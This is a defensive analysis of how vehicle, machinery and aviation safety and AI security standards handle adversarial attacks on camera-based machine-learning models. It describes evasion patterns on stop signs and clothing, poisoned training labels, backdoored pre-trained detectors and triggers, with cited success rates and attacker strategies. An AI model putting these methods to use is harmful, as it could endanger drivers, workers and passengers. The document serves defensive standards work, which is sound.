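Hawkins, who works on safety cases at the University of York, belongs to the British committee that mirrors the ISO subcommittee behind ISO/PAS 8800. His example is a camera system that detects stop signs:

| Stage | Content of ISO/PAS 8800 | Stop sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Refine the vehicle-level requirements and trace each refined one to its origin | Detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, and locate them to within 1.2 metres |
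| Design | Justify the choice of AI technology and define measures against its errors | Adapt an object detector from an autonomous truck |
| Data | Define a data life cycle, analyse the data for insufficiencies and specify countermeasures | About 52,000 pictures from German roads, without signs that Britain does not use |
| Verification and validation | Test the model alone and within the vehicle system, with pass/fail criteria | Separate test pictures, including partly hidden signs in fog and low light |
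| Operation | Collect field data, re-evaluate the safety argument and retrain the model if necessary | Not part of the example |

Developers repeat the stages. If a test reveals a weakness, they refine the requirements or report the limitation to the vehicle's safety engineers.

Throughout, they build an assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the AI. ISO relies on this argument because AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that suit every product. This flexibility is reasonable, but it means the argument covers attackers only if its writers include them.

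*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists recommended inputs for AI safety requirements, including functional requirements, vehicle-level safety requirements, a definition of the inputs the system will encounter, safety properties, safety analyses and insufficiencies found in operation. The list does not include a threat analysis. However, according to Hawkins, developers may trace a refined requirement to "assumptions or critical scenarios". The security team's description of a sticker attack could count as a critical scenario, although nobody is required to ask for it.

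No requirement in the stop sign example concerns an attacker. Hawkins limits the example to functional insufficiencies and does not apply every clause, so the example is only modest evidence about the whole document.

The 95% requirement illustrates why the omission matters. A car sees each stop sign in many frames, so it can tolerate a few misses. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing a sign in ten successive frames would be

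0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 trillion

But stickers stay on a sign from one frame to the next. Suppose that, of 20 stop signs, a model detects 19 in every frame where they appear and misses the other in every frame. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, the model meets the 95% requirement on average, but the car drives through one stop sign in 20. Mud can have the same effect, so safety engineers should measure errors per sign as well as per frame. Unlike mud, an attacker can choose which sign the car misses.

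### Robustness as a safety property

ISO/PAS 8800 lists safety-related properties that developers can use in the assurance argument. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) names those that concern the model: robustness, generalisation, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness. Robustness means the model still performs well when its input changes somewhat.

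Of the documents they compared, Pavlitska and colleagues consider ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive on risks specific to machine learning. It recommends redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation (adding altered pictures to the training data). They report that UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous vehicles, explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerabilities.

No heading in ISO/PAS 8800 mentions cybersecurity, attacks or adversarial inputs. The more detailed contents of the August 2024 draft include "robust learning" and sections on data unlike the training data, but nothing explicit about attackers. The robust learning section may well cover adversarial training. It is therefore most likely that ISO/PAS 8800 treats adversarial inputs, if it covers them at all, as examples of poor robustness, and that it does not require developers to analyse attackers as a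 cause.

By contrast, Automotive IQ's trade article *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems* says that the document does address cybersecurity and emphasises protecting AI algorithms and vehicle communications from malicious attacks. The article describes this only in general terms, and a 172-page document could easily include such a recommendation without giving it a heading. The recommendation would still be much weaker than a requirement to find out whether stickers can fool the model.

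The robustness requirement in Hawkins's example shows how extensive ordinary testing can be. The model must reach a mean average precision (a combined score for finding, labelling and locating signs) of at least 0.90 across four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obscuration and three of damage to the sign. These levels give 1,728 combinations, and the data must represent every viable one.

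Stickers covering a tenth of a sign fall within this range of obscuration. But the pictures for that category will probably show branches, snow or random patches. The model could score well on these and still fail against a pattern optimised to fool it.

Hawkins also describes tests in which a tool called DeepCert increases the haze in a picture until the model no longer meets its requirements. The selected model still reached 0.90 at a haze level of 0.5. Haze suits this method because a tester can increase it gradually. But stickers can vary in number, position, shape and colour, so a tester has to search for the most harmful arrangement.

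Two requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 could justify such a search. Developers must verify the AI system to gain confidence in the "absence of unintended functionality and properties", and a hidden trigger is surely an unintended property. They must also derive test cases using a suitable combination of methods, one of which is error guessing, in which testers predict failures from experience. A tester who knows about sticker attacks could include them, but the document does not require it.

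### Poisoned data and reused models

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must analyse their data sets for insufficiencies and their root causes, then specify countermeasures and trace the data requirements to the safety requirements. This is more systematic than the advice on poisoning in TR 5469, but the developers are looking for missing, unbalanced or inaccurate data, and a poisoned data set may look complete and balanced.

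In the stop sign example, trained staff label the pictures mostly by hand, and someone checks a random sample. Suppose an attacker has mislabelled 50 of the 52,000 pictures and the company checks 500. The probability of finding at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 50/52,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 38%

The company would probably take a single wrong label for an honest mistake and correct it, leaving the other 49 in place. It would have a better chance of finding them if it also looked for patterns, such as whether all the errors came from one person or involved the same small yellow square.

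Hawkins requires people outside the development team to create the verification data, which makes it harder for one person to corrupt both the training data and the verification data.

Hawkins builds the truck model by retraining an existing network, because the driving scenes are similar and training takes less effort. This gives attackers another opening. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that such retraining changes the model's learned parameters, which invalidates earlier evidence of its safety. But retraining may not remove a trigger that someone has hidden in the original model, so the buyer would need to investigate where that model came from as well as test the new version.

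*The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"* (Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi, 2025) cites experiments in which researchers poisoned lane detection systems so that physical patterns in the real world triggered misbehaviour. The attacks withstood various defences.

Wooderson and colleagues at the HORIBA engineering group also list attacks on other vehicle functions. Traffic sign recognition is vulnerable to evasion by adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause the model to misclassify them. Models that predict battery health are vulnerable to poisoning and to model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model or its parameters.

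*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating how much charge a battery has left, treats ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 as sufficient for a system without complex sensors. These are sensible choices for safety, but a company that used only these two standards could complete its assurance argument without considering whether an attacker might alter the battery data.

### Monitoring after the sale

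ISO/PAS 8800 has a full clause on measures during operation, with headings on field data, re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and retraining and reapproval of the model. These activities would help against attacks, because researchers may publish a new attack method years after a car's approval.

Wooderson and colleagues say that attackers have an advantage over manufacturers. A manufacturer has limited time to find weaknesses before production, while attackers have the vehicle's whole service life and need to succeed only once. Continuous assurance reduces this advantage, provided the people who monitor new attacks can trigger a review of the safety argument. Monitoring also adds a risk, because retraining on field data gives attackers another chance to poison the model.

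### Cybersecurity in ISO/TS 5083

ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification that covers the design, verification, validation and operation of vehicles at levels 3 and 4 of automation. At level 4, the vehicle does not depend on a person to take over. The specification exempts systems that were already in use or under development when it was published.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) lists "connections to cybersecurity concerns" among the main changes from its predecessor, the 2020 technical report TR 4804. Its scope statement says that it outlines "cybersecurity considerations". Simkin's slides about the draft quoted stronger wording, which said that such considerations would be outlined "throughout all described steps".

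The table of contents has only one heading on cybersecurity, which covers monitoring related to the safety of automated driving. The passage is less than a page long and is in the general part of the clause on operation, not the part headed "Requirements and recommendations". It could still be useful, because a monitoring team that received safety data could notice several cars misreading the same stop sign within a day and send someone to inspect it, a pattern the team would miss if it looked only for network intrusions.

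PlaxidityX's *New ISO/TS 5083 Safety Standard Highlights Linkage between Cybersecurity and Functional Safety* describes ISO/TS 5083 as requiring companies to integrate security risk assessment, monitoring and vulnerability management into their safety processes. PlaxidityX sells products for these tasks, so it has an interest in a strict reading of the standard. Even if this description is right, the requirement concerns the security of the whole vehicle and does not specify how to test a learned model under attack.

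ISO/TS 5083 has a 17-page informative annex on learned models, Annex B. ISO/PAS 8800 describes this annex as an application of its own guidance to automated driving, so the annex probably has the same focus on unintended errors.

### Learned models in ISO/SAE 21434 and the UN rules

ISO/SAE 21434 describes a process for managing security risks. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) notes that specific attacks are outside the standard's scope, so it does not mention stickers or poisoned data, just as it does not mention particular computer viruses. The process is general enough that it could cover these attacks. The two follow-up projects that Wooderson described, on assurance levels and on verification, also do not deal specifically with AI.

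Pavlitska and colleagues show that engineers can apply the threat analysis to a learned model. In one of their scenarios, a sticker on a vehicle makes another car's model wrongly detect an empty road. They rate the attack's feasibility as medium because the attacker must get physically close, but rate its impact and risk as high. They also rate the feasibility of data poisoning, in which an attacker uploads manipulated pictures into the training data, as high. Their proposed treatments include adversarial training against the sticker attack and monitoring the data set's integrity against poisoning.

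UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to assess the risks to each vehicle type, which gives them a legal reason to do such an analysis. The threat list in its Annex 5 covers servers, communication channels, software updates, human error, external connections, and vehicle data and code, but it does not name learned models. A poisoned model fits well under the entry for software that is corrupted before an update, even though the update process is intact. Stickers that fool a model are harder to place, because they corrupt neither a message nor the software.

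The UN rules on automated driving have so far relied on Regulation No. 155 for cybersecurity. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to demonstrate protection against cyberattacks by complying with it. In August 2025, Wooderson and colleagues reported that the UN forum WP.29 was discussing possible rules for AI-based systems in vehicles, but that the content and timing of those rules were unclear.

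### Mud, vandalism and attacks

If mud splashes onto a stop sign and a car's model classifies it as a speed limit sign, the mud is a triggering condition under ISO 21448. If someone copies the mud's shape with brown stickers to cause a crash, the image, the model's error and the danger are the same, but the case falls under ISO/SAE 21434. The same remedy may work in both cases, such as training the model on altered signs or checking its output against a map.

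In an intermediate case, fans of a band may put its stickers on a stop sign without thinking about cameras. They do so deliberately, but they aren't attacking any car. The stickers are part of the vehicle's surroundings, so ISO 21448 should cover them. Safety engineers therefore can't dismiss stickers as purely a security matter, but they only need to consider the kinds that people put up for reasons other than attacking cars.

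*Organization of machine learning based product development* (2019) recommends organising development around ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434, although it notes that they do not explain how to make systems with learned components safe. Dividing the work by cause makes sense because it assigns each cause to people who know how to assess it. Safety engineers can estimate how many road signs are muddy, and security engineers can estimate how much skill and time an attack requires. A system that reads muddy signs correctly may still be vulnerable to attack, since an attacker who finds that brown patches no longer work can try another pattern.

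The opposing argument starts from the model's weakness. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* uses the improvement process of ISO/PAS 21448, the predecessor of ISO 21448, to examine which parts of a vehicle fail when an attacker compromises some of its sensors. It considers the concept of performance limitation compatible with this kind of evaluation. A safety engineer mainly needs to know whether the car stays safe when a sensor is wrong, and part of the answer does not depend on why the sensor is wrong.

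Pavlitska and colleagues reach a similar view through a joint workflow, in which engineers define the system once, carry out hazard and threat analyses side by side, and compare the resulting goals. They find that safety and security are most strongly connected in robustness, because sensitivity to small changes both causes accidents and helps attackers. Differences between the two analyses can also be useful. For example, they rate a model's tendency to accept impossible scenes, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, as having a relatively low safety impact but a higher security risk, because an attacker can stage such a scene.

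Their tables also show what can go wrong when the threat and hazard analyses overlap too much. The threat analysis includes an unfamiliar object that makes the model fail, and its feasibility rating refers to how rare such objects are, which describes frequency rather than what an attacker needs. The hazard analysis includes crafted adversarial inputs. The usual method requires an exposure rating for these, although the attacker decides when and where they occur.

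When safety and security are strictly divided, a safety case can omit attacks entirely. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a detailed safety case for a learned component that detects pedestrians and triggers emergency braking. It leaves out all security concerns because the draft of ISO 21448 excluded attacks. This was legitimate for a research project with a stated scope, but in a real car, the claim that the braking system is safe would be incomplete unless another team had examined whether someone could hide a pedestrian from the model.

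On paper, responsibility for malicious stickers is fairly clear. ISO/SAE 21434 assigns it to the security team, and UN Regulation No. 155 makes the manufacturer answerable to the approval authority. But, as in aviation, only the machine learning developers can make the model more resistant, and they take their requirements from the safety process under ISO/PAS 8800.

The safety team should therefore identify the natural conditions that the system must handle, and the security team the attack scenarios, but the developers should receive one set of robustness requirements that covers both. A company can already do this by treating attack scenarios as critical scenarios under ISO/PAS 8800, although neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor ISO/SAE 21434 clearly requires it.

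### Revisions and new projects

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, little more than a year after publication. The document's entry also lists two abandoned projects for new parts. On 3 March, ISO registered preliminary projects for a full international standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 is to contain definitions and concepts, and Part 2 is to cover general requirements and the life cycle. Later parts could add detailed requirements for machine learning.

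Both scopes refer to undesired behaviour "due to AI errors" instead of naming the three sources of risk in ISO/PAS 8800. A misread stop sign is an AI error whether mud or an attacker caused it, so the new wording makes it easier to include attacks, although neither scope mentions them.

The working group on safety and AI began two further projects on 2 June 2026. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists a technical report with worked examples, TR 25016. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* lists another, TR 25026, where attack tests would fit well. As technical reports, they could provide methods but could not impose requirements. ISO also began revising ISO/TS 5083 in December 2025, and the project's scope still briefly mentions cybersecurity considerations.

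The revisions will also have to deal with language models. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models in vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, which is whether a model does what people want. If a car's language model can influence how the car drives, an attacker could try to manipulate the model with words instead of stickers, and a test with fog and glare would not reveal that weakness.

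Wooderson and colleagues name two standards projects specifically on the security of AI: a European standard on cybersecurity specifications for AI systems, and ISO/IEC 27090 on threats to AI systems. Both are for industry in general, and neither was beyond the early stages of development in August 2025.

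## General AI security standards and what they lack for safety use

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a binding law that names attacks on learned models. Three recent standards, the draft prEN 18282, ETSI EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 27090, deal with these attacks for all kinds of AI systems. They give engineers a list of attacks to consider and tests to run but, as far as is publicly known, do not define how much resistance to attack a safety function needs.

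### Article 15(5) of the AI Act

The AI Act imposes its main technical duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 15(5), these systems must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five problems. For a camera that stops a robot arm when it sees a person, they could look like this:

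| Term in the Act | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone labels people in yellow helmets as background in the training pictures |
| Model poisoning | A pre-trained network that the developer downloads contains a hidden trigger |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | A pattern on overalls makes the model miss whoever wears them |
| Confidentiality attacks | Someone queries a camera until they can copy its model |
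| Model flaws | The model reports a person only when it is so certain that half-hidden people do not count |

The Act, like EASA's guidance, uses the word "unauthorised", which is a poor fit for a contractor who mislabels pictures. But the Act's list of attacks does not depend on who carries them out, so a careful provider would count contractors as possible attackers.

Article 15(5) names the attacks and requires measures against them, but it leaves the methods to standards. It does not define what evidence is sufficient, beyond requiring that solutions be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

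### How the Act reaches the three sectors

Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on when standards became available, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. The duties will therefore start as scheduled even if the standards are late again.

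The amendment also changed how the Act applies to machinery. Annex I lists EU product laws in two sections. The high-risk duties apply directly to AI in products under Section A. For products under Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Article 15 is not one of them. The laws on aircraft and road vehicles have always been in Section B, and the amendment moved the Machinery Regulation there too.

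| AI safety component in | How Article 15 applies | From |
|---|---|---|
| Water, gas or electricity supply | Directly, as a use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Pressure equipment | Directly, if an independent body must assess the product | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Aircraft | Through later aviation rules | No date |
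| Road vehicles | Through later vehicle rules | No date |

The Act therefore still applies directly to some industrial systems. For example, a learned model that decides when to open a chemical vessel's relief valve could come under Article 15 in August 2028, but the robot camera will not.

The Commission has a stronger obligation for machinery than for aviation or road vehicles. The new machinery requirements must reflect those of the AI Act and provide a consistent level of protection. For AI safety components in aviation, the Commission only has to take the Act's requirements "into account" when it writes rules, without interfering with existing certification. The July amendment extended this duty to seven more articles of the EU's aviation regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as a narrower change than the one for machinery. The laws on vehicle approval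 contain similar clauses. All of these clauses bind the Commission and place no duties on aircraft or car makers. EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 is the first attempt to put them into practice in aviation.

The amendment also redefined "safety component" as a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure or malfunction would endanger them. Under the recitals, functions that serve only convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation do not meet the first part of the definition. The second part could still include a model that optimises a robot's path for speed, if a wrong path could injure someone. It is debatable whether a model "fails" or "malfunctions" when a printed pattern causes a wrong output but the model is running exactly as trained.

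A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a product model before the relevant date can go on selling identical units without meeting the high-risk duties. A significant change to the design ends this exemption. Retraining the product's machine learning model to resist a newly published attack might make the provider subject to the full duties, which gives it a reason not to retrain.

### prEN 18282

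CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard *prEN 18282* (2026) is meant to turn Article 15(5) into detailed requirements. Under it, the provider describes the circumstances in which the system will operate and the assets that need protection, then identifies vulnerabilities, threats and risks. The provider then selects measures, tests them and documents the results.

The clause on measures groups them by attack, then by the five verbs in the Act. For the patterned overalls, the robot builder might prevent errors by training the model on altered pictures, detect attacks by checking for unusual patterns, respond by stopping the arm, and resolve the weakness by retraining the model. Until the retraining is done, it could control the consequences by limiting the arm's speed.

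Another clause covers tests for poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks, as well as red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker. For evasion, the provider has to identify the relevant attacks and address what the attacker is assumed to know. This assumption matters because a camera that resists attackers who don't have its model may still fail against someone who has a copy. The standard also has a section on which life-cycle events trigger new tests.

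The definitions suit physical attacks better than those in IEC 62443 or DO-326A. Model evasion is any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, whether or not the attacker breaks into anything. The definition of an adversarial example is narrower because it requires a "small perturbation" of a normal input, and wearing brightly patterned overalls is not a small change.

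prEN 18282 covers only the AI-specific part of security. DIN's *prEN 18282* (2026) notes that it leaves out conventional cybersecurity and is not written for any particular sector. The robot builder would still need IEC 62443 for the camera's network connection.

The draft was due to go out for public comment in August 2025 but did so only in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC members collected comments until mid-July, and a formal vote has to follow. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027, but the standard gains its full legal effect only when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Providers that follow it then benefit from a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

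This presumption will also matter for machinery because, until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers may use those cited under the AI Act to show that they meet the corresponding machinery requirements. prEN 18282 could therefore become the first standard with legal weight in Europe that requires robot builders to address attacks on machine learning, such as overalls with a pattern that stops a detector from recognising the wearer.

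### The promise of objective criteria

According to its scope clause, prEN 18282 provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal. This is the most promising statement in the general documents because it addresses what counts as sufficient evidence, which the sector documents leave open.

CEN-CENELEC sells the draft, and the free preview ends in the definitions, so the criteria are not freely available. The table of contents shows the section "Acceptance criteria" starting on the same page as four other headings, so it can be only a fraction of a page long. That is enough space for a rule such as "the provider shall set a pass mark before testing and justify it", but not for thresholds for different kinds of systems. Other criteria may appear among the individual measures or under "Required outcomes", a short section near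 the beginning.

The introduction also suggests that the criteria are about procedure. It includes a warning that the standard does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible because defences become outdated quickly, but it means that two providers could both comply with different levels of robustness.

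### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is much shorter and is free to download. Its 13 principles cover five phases, from secure design to the disposal of data and models at the end of a system's life. For example, companies have to evaluate threats, secure the supply chain, document their data and models, do appropriate testing, and monitor the system's behaviour. For each principle, the document indicates who in the supply chain is mainly responsible, which helps when one company trains a model and another installs it.

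The standard defines adversarial attacks and data poisoning, but its main text covers all 13 principles in about six pages, which leaves little room for technical methods. ETSI gives implementation examples in a separate report, TR 104 128, and guidance on checking compliance in a specification, TS 104 216.

The ETSI standard was the first of the three to be finished. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Estonia's catalogue entry lists no related EU directive or regulation, so the standard does not offer the legal benefit planned for prEN 18282. *Meeting the new ETSI standard for AI security* (AI News, 2026) describes it as a benchmark alongside the AI Act, which is accurate, but meeting the standard does not prove compliance with the Act.

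### ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC (2026) published 27090 on 14 October. It is a full international standard, but its content is guidance. Its stated aim is to help organisations understand the consequences of AI-specific threats and how to detect and mitigate them.

ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary on a website about information security standards, counts at least a dozen threats in the standard, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection (smuggling instructions into a language model's input). The standard gives each threat about a page on how the attack works, its possible effects, and how to detect and mitigate it. One clause covers how mitigations interact with threats and with each other. An annex maps the attacks to life-cycle stages and assets, which could help a safety engineer find where a poisoned image might enter.

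The commentary makes two criticisms that matter for safety. First, the standard largely disregards insider threats, such as an employee who mislabels training pictures, and accidental causes, such as design flaws and bugs. Second, the standard emphasises detection. An active response requires someone or something to notice the attack, but safety engineers rely heavily on passive controls, which work without detection. For example, a robot arm too weak to injure anyone is safe even if an attack that fools its camera goes unnoticed.

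### Use in a safety case

A safety case for the robot cell has to connect each hazard to a protective measure, and each measure to evidence strong enough for the possible harm. The general documents would supply parts of this. Their attack lists would help engineers find causes they had missed, and records made under prEN 18282 would show which attacks the testers tried and what they assumed about the attacker. An assessor could then accept a limited claim, for example that the camera resists a certain set of printed patterns used by people without access to the model.

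The documents make little use of the severity of harm. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and prEN 18282 repeats that definition. But prEN 18282 separately defines cybersecurity risk as potential loss or disruption from an incident, and a note connects it with harm to an organisation. Under that definition, a stolen model and a crushed hand could both count as serious losses. The draft is designed to feed its results into the provider's overall risk management, so the severity of an injury would have to be considered there. ETSI defines risk assessment in terms of threats to a system's security or functionality.

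The documents also do not appear to scale the required effort to a SIL, DAL or ASIL. The AI Act classes a system as either high-risk or not, so a camera that protects against bruises can be in the same category as one that protects against death. prEN 18282 has no normative references, so its requirements include no part of IEC 61508 or ISO 26262. Because measures must be appropriate to the risk, a developer may do more for the more dangerous machine, but has to decide how much more. EASA's Concept Paper at least adjusts its security objectives to the SAL.

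The results of attack tests are also hard to use in a safety calculation. Suppose testers print 400 different patterns and 20 of them, or 5%, make the camera miss a person. It is tempting to treat 5% as the probability that the arm fails to stop under attack. But an attacker can buy the same camera and try several patterns at home. If each has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of 20 works is

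1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The attacker would then bring only the successful pattern to the factory, where it might work nearly every time. Reducing the 5% to 1% would help, since the attacker would need more attempts to find a working pattern, but it would not make the arm five times as likely to stop once the attacker had found one. A pass mark for such tests would have to account for how many attempts an attacker can make.

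The general documents also cannot specify a safe response to a detected attack. A robot arm can stop if its camera system detects a suspicious pattern, but a car on a motorway cannot stop so easily, and an aircraft a few metres above the runway cannot stop at all. Only a hazard analysis of the particular system shows which response is least dangerous.

### General standards or sector texts

The case for general standards rests largely on the attacks being the same in every industry. Patterned overalls, stickers on a stop sign and coloured sheets beside a runway all exploit a model's sensitivity to its input. If three sets of committees studied these attacks separately, they would duplicate work, and a company that sells one vision model to robot builders and carmakers would have to document the same tests several times. Standards have already begun to share material. For example, prEN 18282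 takes its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090.

There is so far only weak evidence for another argument supporters can make, that a general standard is quicker to revise because nobody has to reopen a whole certification system. ETSI took about three months to go from the voting draft to adoption, but ISO/IEC needed four years for 27090. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* cites the project as an example of ISO's slow procedures, since work began in the year ChatGPT appeared. By contrast, ISO marked its automotive specification ISO/PAS 8800 for revision little more than a year after publishing it.

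Committees that write sector standards know the hazards and what evidence a regulator will accept. An aviation committee can assume that every aircraft has a safety assessment with severity classes, and can attach security work to those classes. A general AI standard also has to cover recruitment software, for which a SIL would be meaningless.

EU legislators had a similar argument over the AI Act. According to Cuatrecasas, Parliament wanted to move all the product laws to Section B, so that each sector would have its own AI rules, but the final text moved only the machinery law. For products still in Section A, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing sector law gives equivalent protection, so that the Act's requirements can be limited.

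A general standard should describe the attacks and how to test for them, and the sector texts should set the severity classes, the effort required at each level and the safe response. The arrangement for machinery could develop this way, because the Commission has to write the AI Act's requirements into a law that already deals with physical injury. ISO and IEC could also make the connection in TS 22440, the specification they are developing from TR 5469, by referring to the tests in prEN 18282 and stating how thorough those tests must be at each SIL.

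## One attack followed through the three sets of standards

Suppose a company trains a neural network to recognise objects in camera images and sells versions of it to three customers. A robot builder uses it to stop an arm when a person enters the cell. An avionics manufacturer uses it to find the runway and show pilots how far they are from the centreline. A carmaker uses it to read speed limit signs, and the car's cruise control adopts the limits automatically.

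Each product faces two attacks. In the evasion attack, someone puts a printed pattern in front of the camera. In the poisoning attack, a contractor who labels training pictures alters some of them so that the model gives a wrong answer when a certain object, the trigger, is in the scene. The companies, severity ratings and feasibility points are illustrative, but the experimental results are real.

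### Printed patterns on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. The attacks are meant to hide a sign from the camera. Because carmakers do not publish their sign-recognition models, the team developed the attack patterns on two freely available ones, then drove each car past the printed patterns.

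The tests covered 30 combinations of attack, development model, car and sign type, with three runs each. In 28 combinations the car recognised the sign every time, and in the other two it never did. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced them. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. The attacks failed in all 18 combinations with speed limit signs.

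The team ran the tests at 5 mph on a car park roof on sunny afternoons, and had to rebuild the attacks because nobody had released the code. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to apply laboratory success rates to products.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory explains part of the difference. They showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted to the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the camera could recognise it, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability p at each of n independent moments, the probabilities for the whole approach are:

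hiding a real sign: pⁿ

showing a fake sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and n = 5, hiding succeeds in 3% of approaches and faking in 97%. But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without memory resisted all six patterns tried on it, and the car that two patterns fooled has memory.

Results for fake signs are much worse for carmakers. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes AI-generated pictures that a car's camera system recognises as traffic signs. On two production cars, with ten runs per scenario, the attack succeeded 97% of the time, and one picture made a 5 km/h limit appear on the display. In a survey, only 21% of people took the fake stop sign for a real one, compared with 90% for a genuine stop sign.

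This experiment covered two cars and two sign types. The observers watched the display, so the experiment does not show that either car would have braked. In a separate simulation with a fake stop sign, the vehicle stopped in all ten runs.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported a successful speed-sign attack on a commercial system. Knowing the model still helps an attacker. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), printed patterns fooled a model known to the attacker almost 80% of the time but worked less well on others. The researchers tested the patterns only on A4 paper.

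### The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs

A large data set might not dilute a few bad pictures, judging by research on language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model learned from more than 40 times as much text as the smallest.

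It is uncertain whether a constant number also suffices for camera models. If it does, large data sets make poison harder to find without making it weaker. Suppose 250 pictures are mislabelled and the company checks a random sample of 500. The probability of finding at least one depends on the size of the data set:

52,000 pictures: 1 − (1 − 250/52,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 91%

1,000,000 pictures: 1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 12%

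To have a 91% chance with a million pictures, the company would have to check about 9,600.

Attackers can also reach data without working for a supplier. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack that could, for around $60, poison roughly 40,000 images, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public list of about 400 million captioned web images.

The attack could also come through a ready-made model. *DETOUR* (2026) considers a malicious provider who publishes a poisoned object detector, a realistic threat because many companies reuse such models to save the cost of training. In one experiment, the trigger was a mug seen from several angles and the false label was "person". For the robot builder, this trigger would only stop the arm unnecessarily, but one that made the detector miss a person would be dangerous.

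Triggers seem to work less well outside the laboratory. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) describes tests on four closed roads with traffic cones as the trigger. The attack succeeded in 57 of 100 pictures, a lower rate than in simulation. The rate fell to between 45% and 49% when the researchers added artificial rain, blur or obstructions.

Wooderson and colleagues list poisoning as a threat to object detection but not to traffic sign recognition. That list now looks incomplete, because *FIGhost* (2025) demonstrates a fluorescent ink trigger on traffic signs that lets the attacker choose when it takes effect. However, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) hypothesizes that inputs a model classifies easily are difficult to poison. If so, a clear speed sign would be a harder target than a half-hidden worker.

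### The steps in each sector

The table gives the intended course of events for the printed pattern, assuming that everyone recognises it as an attack.

| Step | Robot cell | Landing aid | Speed sign reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst effect | The arm crushes a worker | The pilots line up beside the runway | The car brakes hard on a motorway |
| Who should notice the attack | Safety team, in the hazard analysis | Security team, in the threat scenarios | Security team, in the threat analysis |
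| Where they record it | Risk assessment under IEC 62443-3-2 | Risk assessment under DO-326A | Risk assessment under ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Severity | Death | Major, or hazardous in poor visibility | S3, severe |
| Resulting level | SIL 2 for the stop function, SL 2 for its zone | DAL C for the model, SAL 2 or 3 for security measures | Risk value from 2 to 5, depending on feasibility |
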